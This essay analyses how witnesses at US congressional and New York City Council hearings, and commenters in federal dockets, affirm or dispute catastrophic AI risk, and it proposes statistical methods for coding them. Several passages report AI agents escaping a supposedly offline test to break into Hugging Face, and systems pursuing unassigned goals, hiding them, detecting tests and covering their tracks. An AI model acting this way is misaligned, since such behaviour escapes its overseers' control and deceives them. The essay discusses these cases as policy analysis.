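Claims that AI is inevitable are just as ambiguous. Dally told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since anyone can read the published algorithms and send software anywhere in the world. That is a futility argument under the labels used here. Blumenthal also doubted that a pause would happen, and compared AI to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcers. Yet he thought that superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away", and the difficulty of stopping it plainly didn't reassure him.

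Some witnesses made arguments about national competitiveness. Dally asked senators to weigh national security and abuse of the technology against "preserving the U.S. lead". Other remarks resemble competitiveness arguments but have a different basis. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach to regulation because he objected to the approach itself. He didn't say in that passage that America would fall behind.

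Leach did not count how many witnesses held each of these views. Leach complains that the hearings neglected existing harms, such as discrimination and AI's energy use. In the conclusion, Leach calls for extraordinary evidence for the industry's promises but does not ask whether the warnings of catastrophe are well supported.

Leach's witness totals also don't match. In the text, Leach writes that ten of sixteen participants (63%) were industry representatives, but the appendix cited there lists 21 people. Eight of the 21 (38%) are labelled only "Tech Industry". Adding three whom Leach also places in a second category, such as academia, makes eleven (52%), and adding two former employees makes thirteen (62%), the only count close to the share in the text.

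That broad count groups some of the industry's critics with the industry. They include Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who had signed the same letter as Russell, and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI. The count is therefore a poor way to estimate how many witnesses had a motive to play down the danger.

### Worst fears, May and July 2023

At the first hearing, Blumenthal quoted an earlier statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman responded by talking about jobs.

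Altman had answered only about employment until another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that he still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this "could happen a lot of different ways". Because this answer is vague, a coder following the default rule would interpret it by the question, which had begun with the end of humanity, and record an affirmation.

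Altman was more specific about remedies. He proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. He also suggested testing whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet, which is necessary only if loss of control is at least possible. Leach writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the power of the companies building it. That claim is hard to reconcile with Altman's proposal for licences the government could revoke, although critics suspected that licensing would suit a company already big enough to get one.

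Altman also argued that a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open source developers and researchers working at a smaller scale. Concern about the burden on them is compatible with concern about the largest models, and he evidently thought so too.

Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself". She preferred to build on existing regulators, while Altman and Marcus wanted a new agency. A coder would label this as jurisdiction and "other", plus cost for her warning about hindering innovation. Her argument includes no view on catastrophe. Someone who thinks the danger lies entirely in how people apply a model would naturally favor rules about uses, but plenty of people with that view still fear that terrorists could misuse AI.

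Senator John Kennedy came closest to asking all three witnesses together about extinction. He offered some hypotheses, including that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everybody, on purpose or by accident, and asked what rules they would write. The witnesses answered without objecting to the premise, but Kennedy had asked them to assume it was true, so their answers are almost no evidence that they believed it.

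In July the subcommittee heard from Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei focused on biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether its models could help someone make one. He said that models at the time could supply some of the hard-to-find steps, though incompletely and unreliably. A straightforward extrapolation, he said, suggested that models might fill in the rest within two to three years, which would enable many more people to carry out a large attack.

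Bengio testified that researchers who used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away now thought it might take years or a couple of decades. Russell wanted the law to force a system off the market if it did certain things, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers.

These arguments are fuller than anything in the 2024 docket extracts, and specific enough to question. A sceptic could have asked Amodei how much of the missing help a determined student could get from a library, or how reliable an extrapolation from two or three generations of models is. The subcommittee invited nobody who was likely to ask such questions, which is mostly why the July panel produced no denial.

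### Dally's denial

Dally testified on 12 September 2023 with Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. In his prepared testimony, he acknowledged that some people feared AI would escape human control, but called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction and not reality". He argued that AI is a software program limited by its training, its inputs and the kind of output it can produce, so people will always decide how much decision-making power to give it.

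This meets the test for a direct dispute, because it would be very odd to add "but it may well escape our control". It reaches the middle level of the depth scale because Dally gave a reason but did not address any particular argument for the danger. He disputed the premise that humans could lose control, but his reason does not bear on whether a person could use AI to make a weapon.

Under questioning, he explained his reasoning to the senators. A program takes an input and produces an output, he said, and it can't cause harm unless somebody connects that output to something harmful. He wanted to keep a human in the loop for critical applications.

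This argument has some merit. A chess program, however strong, can only move pieces, and a company can choose not to let a language model operate a power station. Unlike most denials, the argument also gives engineers a practical rule.

People connect AI to things because that makes it more useful. A model that writes software is already connected to the world through whoever runs the software, and a model that talks to people can ask them to do things. "Humans will always decide" is also much less comforting if the humans are competing, since each may prefer to hand over a bit more power than the last. Dally's own testimony supports this concern, because if AI can no longer be contained and anyone can copy the software, thousands of strangers will decide how much power to give it, and the careful ones can't decide for the rest.

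Smith, sitting beside him, asked for "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure, comparing them to the emergency brakes that engineers build into other machines. Someone who expects control to hold can still want such a brake, just as people who trust elevators want them to have brakes. But Smith treated control as something that engineers and regulators have to secure, while Dally treated it as inherent in software.

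Events in 2026 were a better test of Dally's claim that "humans decide". During an internal OpenAI test that was supposed to run without internet access, AI agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. If Dally's claim means that people will succeed in confining a system when they try to, the incident is evidence against it. A defender of Dally could say that humans did decide, because OpenAI's staff chose to run the agents on computers from which escape was possible. But if the claim covers human mistakes like this one, it is true and gives no reassurance.

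Nvidia's leadership has not come round. In September 2026, after a resigning Anthropic engineer had warned that AI might kill everyone, the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called such worries "made up", as Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, reported. That wasn't testimony, and the phrase by itself is a bare denial. Dally's version from three years earlier remains the more useful one because it can be checked. (Nvidia sells most of the chips on which companies train AI, and would lose business if governments slowed the training down. This is a reason to look hard at its argument, but the argument has to stand or fall on what it claims about software.)

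Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee a week after Dally. He mainly argued for sharing models openly. His argument for openness, like those of the NTIA commenters, doesn't count as a denial that AI is dangerous.

### From licences to the race with China

Former employees gave many of the warnings at the last of the "Oversight of AI" hearings, in September 2024. Saunders told senators that human-level AI might be as little as three years away, and that it could cause catastrophic harm by carrying out cyberattacks on its own or by helping people create new biological weapons. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that outsiders didn't understand how seriously the leading companies took the goal of building such systems. Toner was partly reporting what insiders believed, which is weaker evidence of danger than a technical result,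 but quite good evidence that insiders privately took the subject seriously.

At the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on winning the AI race in May 2025, Altman said that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous", although he had asked the Senate for a very similar requirement two years earlier.

The simplest explanation for the change is that Altman was still willing to affirm the risk but no longer wanted the kind of rule he had once supported. His answer was about America's lead, and only two months earlier OpenAI had told the White House that frontier models could worsen the risk from biological and other weapons. A coder who recorded only whether a witness favoured regulation would conclude that Altman had become sceptical of the risk.

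Catastrophe also came up at a hearing about rivalry with China. In June 2025, at a House committee hearing titled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", Mark Beall described a second race, against "our own creation".

Witnesses sometimes used "risk" in a different sense. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing in June 2026, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, testified about the risks that the AI industry poses to the economy and the public, whether or not there is an investment bubble. A keyword search would find both her testimony and Kokotajlo's, described next, and might well group them together.

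### Kokotajlo at the Senate, September 2026

The Hugging Face incident changed whom senators wanted to hear from. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a private, hour-long briefing for colleagues on 16 September 2026. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the break-in. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the programme. In the House, members pressed the Speaker to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies.

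Two weeks later a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, chaired by Josh Hawley, held a public hearing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs a small non-profit called the AI Futures Project, published the text of his opening statement. The argument in Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, goes roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to reach superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything, by automating AI research itself. AI already writes almost all of their code. He put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 50%.
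2. Humans would then be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would rely on explanations written by AIs to follow what was happening.
3. Today's systems sometimes pursue goals that nobody gave them, and sometimes hide it. About a thousand agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They knew that it was outside their task and did it anyway.
4. Developers are losing the ability to notice such behaviour. The systems increasingly know when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing, and they are getting good enough at hacking to cover their tracks.
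5. Systems with the wrong goals could therefore be in charge of building their own successors before anyone found out.

Kokotajlo's best evidence concerns the third step. The agents had gone through some alignment training, which is meant to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend, and had scored reasonably well on alignment tests. The incident therefore shows that a reasonable score doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but not how often such failures happen or whether they get worse as models improve.

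The fourth step matters more to the argument, but Kokotajlo offered less support for it at the hearing. He predicted that tests "will soon provide almost no evidence" about behaviour in new situations. In his five minutes he gave no measurements of the decline and relied on two quotations from Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI. Selsam had written that he barely looked at raw code anymore and that models would increasingly seem aligned when they weren't. An insider's admission is some evidence, but it is still one person's impression.

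An opponent could point out that people caught the agents. They could also argue that each public failure makes companies more careful, or that researchers will find better ways to inspect a model before anyone automates the whole research process. Kokotajlo would presumably answer that the next swarm could be hundreds of times larger and run by more capable systems, so noticing this one is a poor guide to whether people would notice the next.

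He answered two other objections in advance, one about cost and one about motive. He wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to cut the share of their computing power spent on AI research and development from around half to, for example, 10%, which he said would free up capacity and lower prices for consumers. He also said that a visible slowdown in the trend towards automated research would prove that the companies' talk of pacing themselves was not "regulatory capture or safetywashing". He seems to have expected senators to hear these objections more often than the claim that the danger was unreal, or at least to find them harder to dismiss.

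Kokotajlo also asked for more transparency. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had been able to investigate only one of several incidents, with six days on OpenAI's premises. He compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park while the owners refuse to discuss the other escapes. Critics of the argument that AI is dangerous should want this transparency as much as he does, because it could show that the incidents were milder than he thinks.

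Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, and Chris Painter of METR also testified. A viewer who watched the full two-hour hearing praised their insights and constructive recommendations in a comment under Kokotajlo's text, which weakly suggests that they did not come to argue that the danger was small. According to the same viewer, Hawley wanted clear liability for developers whose systems cause harm. Kokotajlo reportedly thought liability was necessary but too weak to offset the rewards for being first, and too slow because penalties come long after the damage.

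### The New York City Council asks for a number

Five days later, all 51 members of the New York City Council sat together for the first time since 2022, to consider ten bills on AI. They questioned company staff directly about how big the risk was, which elected officials never did in the dockets.

Former employees spoke first. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic the month before, said it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in extinction. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", according to *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026). The two estimates shouldn't be averaged, because Turner's takeover may not be quite the same event as Coxon's loss of control, and neither is an estimate of the chance of extinction. Kokotajlo testified again,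 this time under subpoena, as did Turner.

Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta spoke next. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each of them to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". In *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, Izaguirre (2026) reports that OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer answered, "I don't know." "I also don't think it matters whether it's 1% or ..." Dwyer said. "None of these levels is remotely acceptable." She added that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control.

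Menin called this "flippant at best". Dwyer repeated that the percentage didn't matter, and said that the commitment to safety did and that OpenAI had made it.

The first part of Dwyer's answer is better than Menin allowed. If a company should refuse to train a model at a 1% risk of catastrophe, it should also refuse at 20%, so arguing about which figure is right won't change the decision. But making an "extremely strong case" that a model is safe enough means showing that the risk is below some level, which requires an estimate or at least an upper limit. Dwyer's standard therefore depends on the number she had just said was irrelevant. Her second answer was weaker, because a commitment to safety is not evidence that a model meets the standard.

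Dwyer counts as affirming the risk. She treated it as real enough that it should stop a company from training a model, and someone who says "I don't know" can't also claim that the danger is tiny. But she didn't say she thought the chance was as high as 1%.

The other companies' statements are harder to code. Izaguirre quotes Logan Graham of Anthropic as saying that "getting this wrong has real consequences, for individuals, institutions, public trust", which is too vague to count and wasn't presented as a reply to Menin's question. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) says in its headline summary that staff from all four companies "could not put a number on the worst-case risk", which covers Google and Meta but doesn't quote their staff. Their exact words matter here because neither "nobody can know" nor "I'd rather not guess" gives a number, but the first may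 be an evidence objection.

A fifth company, SpaceXAI, did not appear despite a subpoena, and Menin planned to go to court over it.

Senator Schumer had asked almost the same question in private at his forum in December 2023, and Russell reported that a number of participants, mostly those with money at stake, had answered zero. No account of the public hearing in New York describes a company giving that answer. The people were different, though, and in the nearly three years between the two events OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company. Shortly before the hearing, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had also all agreed that AI development needed to slow down, so an OpenAI or Anthropic employee who told the council that the risk was negligible would have been contradicting their chief executive.

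The denials around that time came from people who were not testifying. President Trump had dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", as Izaguirre notes, and Huang had called them made up, but neither did so where Menin could ask for his reasoning.

At the hearing, Jumaane Williams, New York City's public advocate, asked the companies which guardrail they would push back against hardest, and why, according to his office's *NYC PUBLIC ADVOCATE QUESTIONS A.I. INDUSTRY LEADERS ABOUT DANGERS AND SAFEGUARDS* (2026). The question is a good way to find out what a company fears from regulation. A direct answer would probably be about cost, competitiveness or jurisdiction, so a coder should give little weight to the lack of a denial.

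Mayu Tobin-Miyaji testified for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). In the headline of its account of her testimony, EPIC called for addressing the harms "already affecting New Yorkers". That call gets no label unless she also ranked those harms above future catastrophe.

### Prepared statements and answers

The table categorizes passages discussed in this section and records whether the witness or a questioner chose the topic. Because it covers only the most relevant passages, its totals can't be generalized to all witnesses.

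| Witness | Date | Setting | Point | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | May 2023 | answers | AI could do significant harm to the world; spare small developers | affirmation, cost |
| Montgomery, IBM | May 2023 | statement and answers | Regulate uses of AI, through existing bodies | cost, jurisdiction, other |
| Amodei, Anthropic | July 2023 | statement | Models may soon help many more people to make biological weapons | affirmation |
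| Dally, Nvidia | September 2023 | statement and answers | Uncontrollable AI is science fiction; AI is already everywhere; protect the US lead | direct dispute, futility, competitiveness |
| Saunders, formerly OpenAI | September 2024 | statement | Human-level AI could cause catastrophic harm within years | affirmation |
| Altman, OpenAI | May 2025 | answer | Approval before release would be disastrous for the US lead | competitiveness |
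| Kokotajlo, formerly OpenAI | September 2026 | statement | Automated AI research is a recipe for disaster | affirmation |
| Dwyer, OpenAI | October 2026 | answer | Even a 1% risk of catastrophe is unacceptable | affirmation |

Questioning changed the witnesses' testimony in different ways. Altman moved from discussing jobs to discussing global harm because Marcus kept pressing the point. Dally had already made his denial in his prepared text, and he explained his reasoning when questioned. Dwyer, in response to a question, said that no such level of risk was acceptable, which was OpenAI's strongest statement that day, but she also admitted that she didn't know what the level was.

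Altman's 2025 answer shows the risk of relying too much on questions to learn a witness's views. He was asked whether approval rules would hurt the United States, and he answered that question. To learn whether he still feared what he had described in 2023, a senator needed to ask him about it.

The compensating advantage of prepared statements is that witnesses have time to build an argument. Kokotajlo could not have laid out his five-step argument in answer to a few rounds of questions. A careful rebuttal would take about as much preparation, so it would also fit best in a written statement, but Dally devoted only a few sentences of his to rebuttal.

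## Estimating how often the risk is disputed

Dally disputed catastrophic risk, and the Alliance for the Future arguably did too. But the documents coded so far aren't a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how common such disputes are. Making that estimate mostly takes ordinary survey statistics. Disputes seem to be rare, though, so even with a small error rate, documents wrongly coded as disputes can outnumber the real ones.

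### What to divide by

Suppose coders read every response to the 2025 Action Plan request and found that 300 organisations opposed regulation and 60 of those mentioned catastrophic risk. Suppose the only organisations to dispute the risk were 30 of those 60. These numbers are invented, since nobody seems to have done the count.

| Divide the 30 by | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 10,068 | 0.3% |
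| Organisations, as counted by IFP | 721 | 4.2% |
| Organisations that oppose regulation | 300 (invented) | 10% |
| Organisations that oppose regulation and mention the risk | 60 (invented) | 50% |

All four percentages are correct, and any of them could be a headline. The 0.3% is nearly useless because most of the responses were about copyright. The 4.2% is better, but some of the 721 organisations only wanted more data centres or teacher training and had no reason to discuss extinction. The last row is the best main figure. Readers of the debate want to know whether opponents of regulation argued that the danger was small when they brought it up, and this figure comes closest to answering that.

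The share of people disputing the risk among those who mention it can be skewed, because people choose whether to bring it up, and someone with a rebuttal ready is probably more likely to do so than someone who finds the whole subject silly. An analyst should therefore always report the mention rate as well, since either figure alone would mislead. In this example the mention rate is 60 out of 300, or 20%, so a fair summary is "A fifth raised the risk, and half of those disputed it."

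The category "opposes regulation" also needs a definition, because OpenAI opposed state laws on frontier models while offering to work with a federal testing body. A workable definition counts an organisation as an opponent if it asks the government to block, remove or override binding requirements on developers of advanced models. People who want regulation but dispute the risk of catastrophe should have a separate row.

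Comments on other subjects also provide a useful comparison. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026 and used language models to label the main concern of each claim. Economics was the main concern in 63% of industry's claims, and law in 67% of law firms' claims. So if companies write mostly about costs in an AI docket, they are doing what they usually do in other dockets, and the cost arguments alone are little evidence that they lack an answer to arguments about catastrophic risk.

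### Copied comments

*Where's the Spam?* (2019) defines a mass comment campaign as a set of identical or nearly identical comments sponsored by an organisation and submitted by its members and supporters. In *Iterative Hand-Coding and Computational Text Analysis*, Judge-Lord (2024) examined 42,426 rulemaking dockets that 60 agencies opened between 2005 and 2020. Campaigns targeted only 816 of them, but those dockets attracted 99% of the comments. 100 organisations mobilised more than 80% of the comments.

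The AI dockets may contain far fewer copies, because an RFI doesn't propose a rule that a campaign could try to stop. After removing duplicates, Aaronson counted only six fewer comments in NTIA's 2024 docket than NTIA did. But one popular form letter could still distort an estimate. For example, if a docket had 400 independent comments, four of which disputed the risk, plus 100 copies of a letter that also disputed it, the share disputing the risk would be 104 out of 500 (20.8%) if every comment were counted, but five out of 401 (1.2%) if the letter were counted once.

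The larger figure also looks much more precise than it is. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points, but it assumes that 500 people each decided separately what to write. Here one author decided for 100 of them, and cutting a single paragraph from that author's text would have lowered the share to 0.8%. A standard way to express this is the effective sample size, which is the square of the total number of comments divided by the sum of the squares of each distinct text's number of copies. That is 500² / (400 × 1² + 100²), or about 24, so the 500 comments estimate a share about as precisely as 24 independent ones would.

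Judge-Lord's way of handling copies would work for AI dockets with small changes:

1. Delete every ten-word phrase that also appears in the agency's own proposal, since commenters often quote it.
2. Find comments that share a ten-word phrase with at least 99 others. (In a docket of 332 comments, a much lower threshold would make sense.)
3. Pick one comment to represent each group, and have a person code it.
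4. Trace the organisation behind each letter, group allied organisations into coalitions, and count each organisation or coalition once.

With this method, Judge-Lord extended the codes from 10,894 hand-coded comments to about 41 million.

Merging similar texts can hide differences between them. In one docket on gambling taxes, several organisations used nearly the same language about dog racing, and coders put them in one coalition. An automated check then showed that one of them wanted an exemption for a type of betting, while the others wanted one for dog racing. Only the first got its exemption. Similarly, someone might copy a trade association's letter about compliance costs and add a paragraph saying that AI will never escape human control. Coders should read whatever people add to a template before discarding the copies.

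Coordinated letters are harder to detect than copied ones, because a company and its trade association may agree on talking points and then write separately, with no ten-word phrase in common. Counting by organisation is defensible because each organisation chose to sign its letter, but ten members repeating their association's position do not provide ten independent judgements about AI. Reporting the share that disputes the risk both by organisation and by coalition would show how much coordination affects the estimate.

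Agencies' published comment totals aren't enough to estimate how often the risk is disputed, partly because agencies handle duplicate comments differently. *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how some agencies post each copy, some attach all the copies to one comment, and some only give a count. Practice varies even within an agency. The names on comments are also unreliable. For *Federal Rulemaking* (2021), GAO surveyed people whose email addresses appeared on comments to ten agencies, and between 5% and 30%, depending on the agency, said they hadn't made the comment.

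### Whether two coders agree

Suppose two people code the same 200 passages. They agree that 8 are direct disputes and 180 are not. Each also marks 6 passages as direct disputes that the other doesn't.

| | Second coder: dispute | Second coder: not a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: dispute** | 8 | 6 |
| **First coder: not a dispute** | 6 | 180 |

The two coders agree on 188 of the 200 passages, or 94%. That is only slightly higher than the 93% agreement the second coder would have reached by marking nothing as a dispute, since the first coder left 186 passages unmarked.

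Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each coder marked 14 passages, or 7%, as disputes. Two people labelling at random at that rate would both say "dispute" 0.49% of the time and both say "not a dispute" 86.49% of the time, so chance agreement is about 87%. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.54. The sleeping coder would score zero. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* describes a strict scale on which 0.40 to 0.59 counts as weak agreement.

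At least one coder marked 20 passages as disputes, but both coders agreed on only eight of them. The share of passages counted as disputes is therefore 4% if both coders must agree and 10% if one is enough.

Kappa also depends on how common the category is. If the coders had disagreed on the same 12 passages but had agreed that 94 others were disputes and 94 were not, kappa would have been 0.88. Researchers should therefore publish the four counts as well as kappa, so that readers can see how often the coders agreed on the rare category.

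### Correcting a classifier's mistakes

A language model can label ten thousand comments in an afternoon, but it will miss some disputes and flag some passages wrongly, and these errors don't cancel out. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real disputes it catches, and its specificity is the share of other passages it correctly leaves unflagged. When disputes are rare, wrongly flagging even a small share of the other passages can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

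Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978. The observed share consists of real disputes that the classifier caught plus false alarms:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

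Suppose a classifier marks 5% of passages as disputes, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The corrected share is 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%, which is about 26 real disputes in a set of 1,000 passages. The classifier correctly marks 21 of these and wrongly marks 29 others, so most of the 50 passages it marks are not disputes.

The answer is very sensitive to specificity. At 0.99 the corrected share would be 5.1%, and at 0.95 it would be zero. Researchers need to know specificity precisely, and they can learn it only by having people code passages that are not disputes. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. Leaving out some small adjustments, it is:

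variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed share, *t* the corrected share, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The model coded *n* passages, and people coded *m*₀ non-disputes and *m*₁ disputes to test it. When disputes are rare, *t* is tiny and the middle term dominates, so most of the precision comes from hand-coding non-disputes, though coding the obvious ones is tedious. With 5,000 passages coded by the model, 100 hand-coded disputes and 200 hand-coded non-disputes, the 95% interval around 2.6% runs from zero to nearly 6%. With 2,000 hand-coded non-disputes, it narrows to between 1.3% and 3.9%.

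False alarms are worse still if the analyst counts documents that contain at least one marked paragraph. If the classifier's errors are independent and its specificity is 0.97 per paragraph, it will wrongly count 46% of 20-paragraph responses that never dispute the risk as disputing it. Analysts should measure error rates for whatever unit they report, or have a person check every marked passage.

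Paragraphs from one letter tend to resemble each other, which affects the margin of error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews that used the 1978 correction, dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole papers instead of individual comparisons. A study of dockets could resample whole organisations or coalitions.

### When coders find no disputes

If coders read a random sample and find no document that disputes the risk, the share in the whole docket could still be above zero. The "rule of three" gives an upper limit for it. If the true share is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* random documents is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting that chance to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. So if coders read 300 randomly chosen responses and none disputes the risk, the share in the docket is probably below 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical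 paper on side effects that no patient in a trial reported, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30 and warns that finding zero events doesn't show that there are none.

The rule works only if the sample is random and the coders would have recognised a dispute. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that check other AI systems for defects, describes a checker that reported no defects in a set that contained some. If a classifier catches only a fifth of real disputes, finding none among 300 responses is about as informative as finding none in a careful reading of 60, and the limit rises from 1% to 5%.

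### Language models as coders

Language models are good at telling whether a comment supports or opposes a proposal, but much less reliable at identifying the comment's argument. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food stamps. Against 150 comments coded by people, the models got the commenter's position right 91% to 96% of the time. When the models had to choose the main argument from 17 categories written by experts, accuracy fell to between 41% and 70%, depending on the model. All four chose the same argument for only 30% of comments.

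The test was somewhat harsh, since many comments make several arguments and the models had to pick one. The scheme described here removes part of that difficulty by letting a coder apply several labels to each paragraph. But the gap is still a reason for caution, because counting disputes requires identifying the arguments, and the models did well mainly at identifying positions.

Models have scored much higher on easier material. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) found that the best low-cost models agreed with the reference labels on 97% to 99% of 1,000 short posts about research. The posts were synthetic, and Haman kept only those on which three stronger models all agreed, which excluded the hard cases by design. *Goodbye Human Annotators?* (Gielens, Sowula and Leifeld) used real debates about basic income and pension reform and, according to Haman's review,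 found high overall accuracy but large differences between types of argument. High overall accuracy is easy to achieve when most passages are "not a dispute", as the example of the sleeping coder showed.

Asking a second model to check the first is a weak safeguard, because both may misread a text in the same way. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a study of instruction files for programming tools, cites a comparison in which models agreed with each other (kappa 0.67 to 0.80) more than they agreed with people (kappa 0.46 to 0.52).

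In July 2026, Paulo Carvão, who had led the 2025 Harvard study of worldviews, published *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* with Adler and other colleagues. They asked six commercial models to rate laws and other documents from 0 to 100 on how much each dealt with antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil rights and safety. The models tended to score the main subject high and the others low. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 both gave the European Union's Digital Markets Act 100 for antitrust, but gave it 2.5 and 0, respectively, for industrial policy. The researchers' own method, which measures how closely passages resemble written descriptions of each subject, gave it 50 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy.

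Carvão and colleagues don't claim that their method is better, and they used a single prompt that imitated how a busy analyst might ask. They also acknowledge that methods like theirs can squeeze scores toward the middle, so some of the contrast may come from their own method. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 spread their scores more widely than the other three models did. Even so, flattened scores would hide a dispute. If a trade association spent fourteen pages on compliance costs and one paragraph on why AI won't seek power, its comment would be classified as an argument about cost. Asking the model about one paragraph and one label at a time should help.

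Researchers can also get the answer they want by trying different models and prompts, even without meaning to. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. Some combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed. Someone hoping to show that industry disputes the risk more often, or less often, than universities do could probably find a model and prompt that produced that result. Newer models may do better, but researchers can find out only by comparing their labels with human ones. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and publishing every combination tried.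 They also found that 100 human labels alone protected against false positives better than 100,000 model labels.

### Searching for "existential" and "catastrophic"

The quickest method would be to search the dockets for words such as "existential" or "catastrophic" and count the results. There seems to be no published test of how well this works for AI comments, but it fails in three ways on documents already discussed.

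A keyword search for terms like "existential" and "catastrophic" also finds passages about other subjects, such as the Harvard Kennedy School group's reference to an "existential challenge" to democracy. Similarly, a start-up could call a licensing fee catastrophic.

A keyword search misses real disputes. Dally's phrase "science fiction and not reality" contains neither search term, and a dispute about biological weapons may mention only pathogens and laboratory skills.

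Searching for the word "existential" also doesn't show which side a writer is on. The Alliance for the Future used it to say that extreme scenarios lacked evidence, while Omaar used it to define a harm she then discussed at length. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their scoring method, which detects that a subject is present but not whether a text promotes or restricts it.

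Keywords are still useful for deciding what to read first. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the social media company Pinterest estimates the prevalence of rare content that breaks its rules. Software scores each item, and the company samples high-scoring items more heavily. It then weights every sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that oversampling likely violations doesn't inflate the estimate. The score is never used to decide whether an item breaks the rules. A long list of search terms could guide the sampling of comments about AI in the same way.

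### A protocol for the missing study

A small team could do the study on the 2024 and 2025 dockets. The 2023 docket is a poor candidate because NTIA's questions gave commenters little reason to mention catastrophe. The team should code witness testimony the same way but report it in a separate table, because committees chose the witnesses.

1. **Sample.** Download every response and convert it to text. Spangher and colleagues could extract usable text from only about 71% of comments, with rates ranging from 43% at NIST to over 95% at NTIA. People should read the files that software can't, because recording them as silent would hide any disputes they contain. Then group copies and near-copies, keeping a record of how many there were and what each sender added.

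2. **Strata.** Separate the dockets, and within each one separate companies, trade associations, think tanks and advocacy groups, universities, other organisations and individuals. After reading each response, coders record whether the sender opposes regulation before they label any arguments.

3. **Sample size for organisations.** Read all of them. There are about 840 across the two dockets, so at half an hour each, a coder would need around eleven weeks of full-time work. A random sample of 300 from the 2025 docket would be cheaper, but if 30 of the 721 organisations disputed the risk, it would contain only about 12 of them. That is too few to compare trade associations with think tanks.

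4. **Sample size for individuals.** Use search terms and a model to pick out likely disputes, read all of those, and read a random sample of the rest. For example, if the software picked out 313 of the 9,313 individual responses from 2025, coders could read those and 600 of the other 9,000. Each of the 600 would stand for 15 responses. Forty disputes in the first group and two in the second would give an estimate of 40 + 2 × 15 = 70, or about 0.8% of individuals. If the 600 contained none, the rule of three would put the share among the 9,000 below 0.5%.

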